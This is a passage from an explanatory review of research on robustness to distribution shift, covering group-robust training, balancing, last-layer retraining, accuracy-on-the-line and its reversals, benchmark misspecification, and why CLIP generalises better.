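Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. It failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group and so did worse on the others.

### Toxic comments

Classifying toxic comments in CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, is a more realistic test. Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% with Group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.9%. Worst-group accuracy was still 22 points below the ERM average, although some of that group's comments may be harder to classify.

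The algorithm contributed little. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight, without any information about demographic groups, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The remaining 0.8-point gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. CORAL and IRM also helped on this dataset, but Koh and colleagues had combined both with equal sampling, and tuning selected the weakest penalty they tried.

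For the 70.0% result, comments were divided into four groups by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Black people. Training with these groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mentioned Black people, but reduced it on some others, such as harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ people. Using 512 groups, one for each combination of toxicity and mentions of eight identities, gave similar results.

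### Balancing the data instead

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested simple alternatives more thoroughly. Reweighting draws examples from small groups or classes more often. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

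| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling also had the best result on Waterbirds, although it used only 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 from each group.

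Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of its training examples contain the negation words, so a network has to learn other features even if the groups aren't balanced. Balancing them discards much of the data the network could use to learn those features.

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues offer an explanation of why discarding data helps linear classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between classes. The most extreme examples determine where such a classifier puts its boundary, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples. This can push the boundary too far towards the smaller group.

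ERM did far better in this comparison than in the one by Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, Group DRO beat ERM by 27.7 points in the earlier comparison but by only 1.6 in this one. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter combinations for every method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This tuning probably explains much of the difference. If so, the earlier result overstates how much a new training objective adds to well-tuned ERM.

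But this way of tuning also requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% of an ERM model chosen with group labels. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

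### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks learn more about the birds in Waterbirds from ordinary training than their errors suggest. They trained a network with ERM on a version of the dataset in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

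So the network had learned features of the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains the network with ERM as usual, then replaces the final layer with one fitted to a small held-out dataset in which all groups are equally large. The new layer is a logistic regression on the existing features, so fitting it takes little computing power.

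DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results were close to Group DRO's, except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO was 3 points better. DFR lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

The result on Waterbirds partly reflects how the dataset is split. The validation set, which supplied the data for the new layer, has equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water, so it should contain more than 100 waterbirds on land. The much larger training set has 56. A developer who set aside part of the training data at random would have far fewer waterbirds on land to use.

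DFR also depends on whether the network has learned the right features. In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in training, the network relied on the digit, which was easier to recognize, and Kirichenko and colleagues could not accurately identify the vehicle from the network's features.

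### Without group labels

Labelling every training example by group can be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes training one model with ERM, finding the training examples it gets wrong, and training a second model that gives those examples more weight. The errors should mostly come from groups where the spurious correlation fails. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 74.1%, barely above ERM's 73.5%.

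*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer without group labels achieved, on average across four datasets, 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy when the data was class-balanced and 76% when it was not.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. In their main comparison, no method had group labels for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 64.3% for simple resampling, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. These averages depend heavily on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.7%, which accounts for 60% of its average gain.

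Yang and colleagues also found a partial solution to the problem of choosing a model. On six datasets, when they stopped training at the peak of worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than at the best possible stopping point. It was 15.0 points lower when they used overall accuracy to decide when to stop.

Class labels probably work as a substitute for group labels because the rarest group often belongs to a rare class. Blond people make up only 15% of CelebA, for example, so giving them more weight also helps blond men. Idrissi and colleagues found that class reweighting gained only 0.4 points over ERM on MultiNLI, where the three classes are equally common.

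Newer evaluations still depend on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every model it compares, including those trained without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares a new method with eight existing ones, five of which need group labels for training or validation.

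### Shifts that balancing cannot handle

Balancing the training data helps with some subpopulation shifts but not others. Yang and colleagues retrained the final layers of ERM networks on balanced data, without using group labels. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where it was a rare class. It did not help where some attribute was rare regardless of class, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training.

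Group labels help more with rare attributes than with missing ones. When Yang and colleagues supplied them, Group DRO beat ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays. On NICO++, it beat ERM by 0.2 points. Some combinations of object and setting never appear in the NICO++ training data, and Group DRO can't give more weight to a group that has no examples.

Training can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without labels for which faces were male, using instead a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as wearing glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. But someone still had to suspect that the network might rely on something related to gender.

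Protecting a model against one spurious correlation may not help it with other shifts. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on images with random backgrounds, the network became more accurate on objects in front of unusual backgrounds but improved only slightly on the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute can increase its reliance on another.

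Even when a minority group is known during training, its makeup can change afterward. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models after changing which species made up a minority group in Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. After a similar change to CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of the PDE method, which had been slightly ahead on the original data, dropped by about 34.7%. The paper's own method held up better, but the same researchers designed the method and chose the test.

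High worst-group accuracy can also come with more false alarms. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) on their worst class. On CivilComments, Group DRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 70.6%, but the lowest precision fell from 57.8% to 49.6%. If the lowest precision was for the toxic class, as seems likely, about half the comments the model flagged were not toxic.

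## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

On many shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data very closely, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. On some shifts this relation doesn't hold, and on others it reverses, so that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy do worse out of distribution (OOD).

The answer affects how to interpret the disappointing results of robustness methods. If accuracy under shift depends almost entirely on ordinary accuracy, developers can raise it by building generally better models and have little need for special methods. But critics argue that the two are linearly related because the standard benchmarks mostly lack the shifts those methods were designed for. In that case, the good benchmark results of empirical risk minimization (ERM) are weak evidence against the methods.

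### The evidence for a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers, on both held-out ID data and shifted data. They transformed both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which serves the same purpose as the logit, and plotted one against the other. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line explains on these axes.

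| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A replication of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
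| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The models still lose accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. Older theory only bounded the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and that bound grows with the distance between the two distributions. Two models with the same ID accuracy could therefore still have very different OOD accuracy.

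Miller and colleagues also changed hyperparameters, stopped training early, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Each change altered both in-distribution and shifted accuracy but left the models on the same line (R² = 0.99). So more data from the same distribution improved accuracy on the shifted images only as much as the gain in in-distribution accuracy predicted.

A high R² is partly due to the wide range of accuracy among the models. Across such a range, a line can fit well even if two models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ by a few points under shift. Miller and colleagues list the trend for camera-trap models trained from scratch among the precise ones, but its fit is loose.

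### A simple model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how a line can arise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d features, which follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes the mean and the standard deviation:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ, σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the original signal, γ rescales the noise, and β sets the size of a movement in a random direction Δ of length 1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ also has length 1. It is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ) before the shift. Substituting the new values gives

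Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is the deviation from it. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is at most (β/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/d). For example, if α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should score about 87.5% under shift, and one with 99% should score about 94.8%.

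The line also requires the noise to keep the same shape. Adding equally strong noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 violates this condition, because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. The fit on such images was poor (R² = 0.44). When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

The most important assumption is that Δ is independent of the classifier. An adversary who chose Δ after seeing the models could break the linear relationship, and pretraining on other data can move models off the line if those data contain information about Δ. A reversed spurious correlation also violates the assumption, because the shift then changes a feature that the models learned to use.

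### Tumour patches and underspecification

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy for the tumour patches in WILDS. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% on patches from a new hospital. Accuracy on the new hospital still varied widely after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

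This is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, where models with the same held-out score can behave differently once the data change. Suppose that both the shape of the cells and the colour of the stain predict tumour at the training hospitals. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on colour could reach the same ID accuracy. If only the colour changes at the next hospital, the first will keep working and the second will fail. Choosing between them requires information that the ID test set does not contain, such as a pathologist's knowledge that the colour is irrelevant.

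Some of the variation may come from the test set instead. Many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so the set contains far fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from altered copies of a few images, and OOD accuracy became more variable. Making the training images more alike had a much smaller effect.

### Inverse correlations

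Underspecification weakens the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data without reversing it. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that the relation also sometimes reverses, and that earlier studies missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

One study took ten networks from the WILDS benchmark, trained on tumour patches with different seeds. It retrained only the final layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at a new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed.

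To cover a wider range of models, they also trained 24 final layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features:

Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h)·∇gⱼ(h)

L(gᵢ) is the classification loss of the i-th final layer, and h is the list of features the network computes from a training image x. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features the layer is most sensitive to, so the penalty is large when two layers depend on the same features. Among these models, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

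The reversal disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only ordinary models after ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. The points then formed a vertical band because the models had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier observed such vertical patterns and reported no inverse correlations.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy on four of five further datasets. In one, models sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the test papers come from a different period than the training papers. Another is Waterbirds, where a conflict between ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy is less surprising because the dataset's makers built a spurious correlation into the data.

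The evidence from the tumour patches is limited. The ordinary models differed little in ID accuracy, the pattern was clearer for some networks than for others, and the clearest reversals came from final layers trained with an unusual penalty. Teney and colleagues also note that the best methods for this dataset, which use extra knowledge of the task, beat all their models on both measures. So the trade-off is not inherent in the task. They do not estimate how common such reversals are.

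Even rare reversals matter when choosing a model. A developer who keeps the model with the best ID accuracy may discard one that would do better under shift. A study that selects its models this way can't detect the trade-off, because it has removed the models that would show it.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can contribute to a reversal. They trained small networks on digits whose colour predicted the label better in training than in testing, and gave some training images the wrong label. Training continued until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with many, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

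The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was again negative among networks that fitted all the noisy labels. It was positive without the noise, and weaker but still positive when early stopping, regularization or a smaller network prevented a perfect fit.

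A network can memorize a wrong label only by using irrelevant details that distinguish that image from others. Each of these "nuisance features" may have little effect on ID accuracy, but a shift that changes many of them can overturn a prediction. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in absolute value. The shift moves these features against the weights by at least γ on average, with random variation of scale σ. If C is the highest score that any example receives before the shift, and C is less than kτγ, the shift turns a correct positive prediction into an error with probability at least

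1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

When τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 20, this lower bound is 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

The shift has to push many features in the harmful direction at once, which the random shift in Miller and colleagues' theory would rarely do. Sanyal and colleagues argue that some misalignment is likely in practice, but the theorem assumes it. In their simulations with linear models, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. This is a useful warning about collecting data indiscriminately, but the satellite experiment combined a built-in spurious correlation with far more label noise than most developers would accept.

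### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line results from badly chosen benchmarks. A test of robustness to spurious correlations should penalize models that rely on them. If higher ID accuracy reliably brings higher OOD accuracy, a model can do well by using every correlation in the training data, including the spurious ones. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified, and conclude that ERM succeeds on many benchmarks because they have this flaw.

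Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Testing the model on patients who had not yet been treated would expose this, but testing it on another hospital's X-rays would not if that hospital's patients with collapsed lungs usually had tubes too.

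An earlier version of the work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gave a condition for a well-specified benchmark. The spurious correlation must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a classifier receives one signal from an object and another from its background. Within each class, the signals are independent and normal with variance 1, and both have mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A classifier that uses only the object signal is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. One that adds the two signals is right Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% of the time, so ERM will favour using both. Now suppose the shift multiplies the background signal's mean by r. The object-only classifier's accuracy stays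 at 84.1%, while the accuracy of the one that uses both signals becomes Φ((1 + r)/√2).

| Background signal after the shift | Object only | Object and background |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (r = 1) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Half as strong (r = 0.5) | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Uninformative (r = 0) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Reversed (r = −1) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Using the background is harmful only if r is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With r = 0.5, the second classifier loses more than 6 points of accuracy but still beats the one that ignores the background. A benchmark with this shift would therefore give higher scores to models that use the background, even though the shift lowers their accuracy.

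Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading out-of-distribution datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show it and looking for natural events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average can hide the results from the few that test for spurious correlations.

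Teney and colleagues call a task "misspecified" when minimizing average training loss conflicts with accuracy on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would consider such a task a well-specified test, so the two groups use the term in almost opposite senses.

A benchmark is not necessarily suitable just because models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data do not fall along a line. According to their theory, a harmful shift in a spurious correlation removes the line, but so can other changes, such as the noise added to CIFAR-10. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that published results on different benchmarks often disagree, and proposes three more direct criteria: ERM should fail on the benchmark, the benchmark should distinguish between methods, and its results should agree with those of other valid benchmarks.

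### How OODSelect finds inverse subsets

A benchmark can show a positive linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data overall, yet contain many shifted examples on which the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly.

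The method looks for a set of S examples on which the models' accuracies correlate as negatively as possible with their ID accuracies. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

corr(a_ID, a_OOD(s)) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

Here a_ID and a_OOD(s) are lists of the models' probit-scaled accuracies, and a_OOD(s) is computed with the weights applied to the OOD examples. The second term keeps the size of the set close to S. The researchers repeated the search for different sizes and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as inverse. The table gives the largest subset with an inverse correlation that they report for each dataset. R is the ordinary correlation. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is less sensitive to outliers.

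| OOD test data | R, all examples | Largest inverse subset | R, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photos from another collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
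| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at another camera | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Chest X-rays are the only dataset whose inverse subset makes up more than half of the test set. The inverse subset for toxic comments may be larger than the table shows, because the next size the researchers report is 50,000.

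The strong positive correlations for all the tumour patches seem to contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no linear relationship on such patches. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. At hospital 5, the rank correlation over all patches is only 0.48, which suggests that some very weak models account for much of the apparent trend.

### Could the subsets arise by chance?

Selecting examples can create an inverse correlation by chance. If fifty models all guessed at random, a researcher with tens of thousands of images could pick those that the models with lower ID accuracy happened to get right. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and measured the final correlations on the remaining 20%, where the first group's lucky guesses would not recur. For 30,000 of the chest X-rays, the correlation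 among the held-out models was −0.99, so lucky guessing is not a plausible explanation.

In other control tests, random subsets generally kept the positive correlation. Selecting examples with some architecture families and testing them on others changed the strength of the inverse correlation for the chest X-rays but did not eliminate it. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than independent random choices would.

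They report that using rank correlations did not change their conclusions, but for some subsets it does. The rank correlations for the 60,000 tumour patches and the 250 sketches are positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the inverse correlations there. For other subsets, such as the one for toxic comments, the rank correlations are still clearly negative.

The researchers held out some models for testing, but no images. Their results show that models with higher ID accuracy reliably do worse on certain known images, but not that anyone could recognize such images in a new batch. The correlation also gives only the direction of the relation, so the loss of accuracy could be small. If a better model gains 5 points across all the X-rays but nothing on the selected 77%, it must gain about 22 points on the rest.

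An inverse correlation doesn't prove that spurious features are responsible. Wrong labels could also produce one, because a better model would more often give the right answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by examining the most frequently misclassified examples, where the correlation was near zero. But this is a weak test, because if every model gets an image wrong, accuracy on that image doesn't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

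Better evidence against wrong labels as the explanation comes from vision-language models that had not trained specifically on the ID data. If wrong labels were the cause, the models with higher ID accuracy should have done worse on the selected examples here too. Instead, accuracy on those examples rose with ID accuracy, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution that these models may have seen the public datasets in pretraining. The hospitals in the X-ray data also followed different labelling guidelines, so a model that learned the training hospitals' guidelines very well might do worse at other hospitals without using any spurious feature.

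The selected images do have some recognizable features. The selected camera-trap photos include infrared images and partly hidden bobcats, while many of the excluded photos show centred bobcats in daylight. The differences are smaller for the X-rays, where one category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs) appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set.

### What the critique leaves of the case against robustness methods

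Given this critique, ERM's good performance on DomainBed and WILDS does not show that ordinary training avoids harmful shortcuts, because using them may barely reduce accuracy on most of the datasets. It also does not show that specialized algorithms would fail to beat ERM on a more suitable test.

But the algorithms are no more useful on the shifts that the benchmarks do contain. The accuracies of models trained on satellite images lie almost exactly on Miller and colleagues' line, yet ERM lost accuracy under this shift, and CORAL, IRM and group DRO did no better. A developer who faces this kind of shift needs higher accuracy, whether or not spurious features cause the loss.

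Teney and colleagues warn that choosing models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy may have hidden better ones. However, in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also chose hyperparameters by accuracy on the test domain, and no algorithm beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than a point on average. They allowed only one evaluation on the test domain per set of hyperparameters, so they could still have missed better models from earlier in training.

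The specialized algorithms do not clearly do better in tests with a harmful shift either. On the coloured digits in DomainBed, IRM did better than ERM only when the researchers used the test domain to choose its settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline algorithms did well on digits with the usual relation between colour and label, but poorly on digits with the relation reversed. The gap between domains shrank when the researchers added a domain with a reversed relation, which gave the algorithms an example of the change they would face.

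*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits. Most existing methods generalized poorly to the target domain, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but it uses unlabelled data from the target domain, so it is not a training-time robustness method.

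Methods for known groups have worked better on this kind of shift, as the gains on Waterbirds showed, but only when developers know which feature is spurious and have some training examples in which the correlation fails.

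## Does training on larger and more varied data help?

Training on larger and more varied data has raised accuracy on ImageNet's natural distribution shifts more than augmentation, adversarial training or changes in architecture have. The gain is largest when the training data include examples of the new conditions, such as sketches for a test on sketches, and it often shrinks when developers fine-tune the model on a narrower task.

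### Mixed results in 2020

Taori and colleagues found mixed results for models trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. The table gives the effective robustness of four kinds of these models on ImageNetV2, in percentage points.

| Model | Additional data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
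| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

The gains did not increase with the amount of data. The ResNet-152 gained most, although the full ImageNet collection has only about 14 million images. The ResNet-101 gained nothing, despite training on 300 times more data than an ordinary ImageNet model, while NoisyStudent gained a little from the same images. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. The two models also had different architectures and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

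Taori and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by training some networks on between 1/2 and 1/32 of the images in each ImageNet class, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged, in line with Miller and colleagues' results for subsets of CIFAR-10. Taori and colleagues caution that all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might help only once accuracy on the original distribution is nearly as high as it can get.

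### How CLIP classifies images

Much larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, a model that learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web. During training, the model is given an image and has to pick out the text that belongs to it from 32,768 randomly chosen snippets, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*.

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder g turns an image x into a list of numbers, and a text encoder h does the same for a text s. Training adjusts both so that the product g(x)·h(s) is larger for an image and its own text than for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the class whose caption gives the largest product:

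predicted class = the j with the highest g(x)·h(s_j)

This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. This 6-point drop is about half that of most ImageNet models. On the rough line calculated earlier from two older networks, an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 64.1% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points. The highest among earlier models trained on extra data was 2.1.

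OpenAI conjectured that ordinary models do well on a benchmark partly by exploiting peculiarities of the dataset they were trained on. CLIP could not do this with ImageNet because it had not been trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. To test the conjecture, OpenAI fitted a new final layer to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percentage points, but average accuracy on seven datasets that measure robustness did not improve.

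OpenAI also found that zero-shot CLIP identified handwritten digits correctly 88% of the time, compared with 99.75% for people. The company attributed this to CLIP's poor generalization to images that its training data did not cover.

### Why was CLIP more robust?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. Its developers had already found that architecture and model size made little difference. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five remaining explanations: the number of images, their distribution, the use of text in training, the use of captions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching pairs.

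To isolate the effect of text, researchers needed images with both captions and class labels, so they traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the images, this text included the class name. They then trained one network on the images and text using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. On most of the natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the original CLIP. Starting with the original CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

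A second experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to recognize altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network used no language model, but it scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

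The evidence did not support the other explanations either. In over a hundred experiments that varied the captions used at test time, some captions increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. To assess the number of images as an explanation, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with random subsets.

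Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Their experiments support the claim that the training distribution is responsible better than the claim that its diversity is. Switching from ImageNet to YFCC made models more robust, but the two collections differ in many ways, and the experiments did not vary diversity on its own. Captions still help indirectly, because developers can gather captioned images from the web without paying anyone to label them.

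Adding more data sources does not always improve robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) studied the effect of combining several web datasets. According to a later summary in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), the combined data gave a level of effective robustness between those that the separate sources gave.

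### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

Researchers designed tests such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, to look unlike ImageNet, but the test images may still resemble those in a web collection. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

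To find out how much such images contributed, they removed them and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s of two images by comparing the features that an existing CLIP model computes for them. They then deleted a web image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > the highest s(t, z) of any ImageNet training image z

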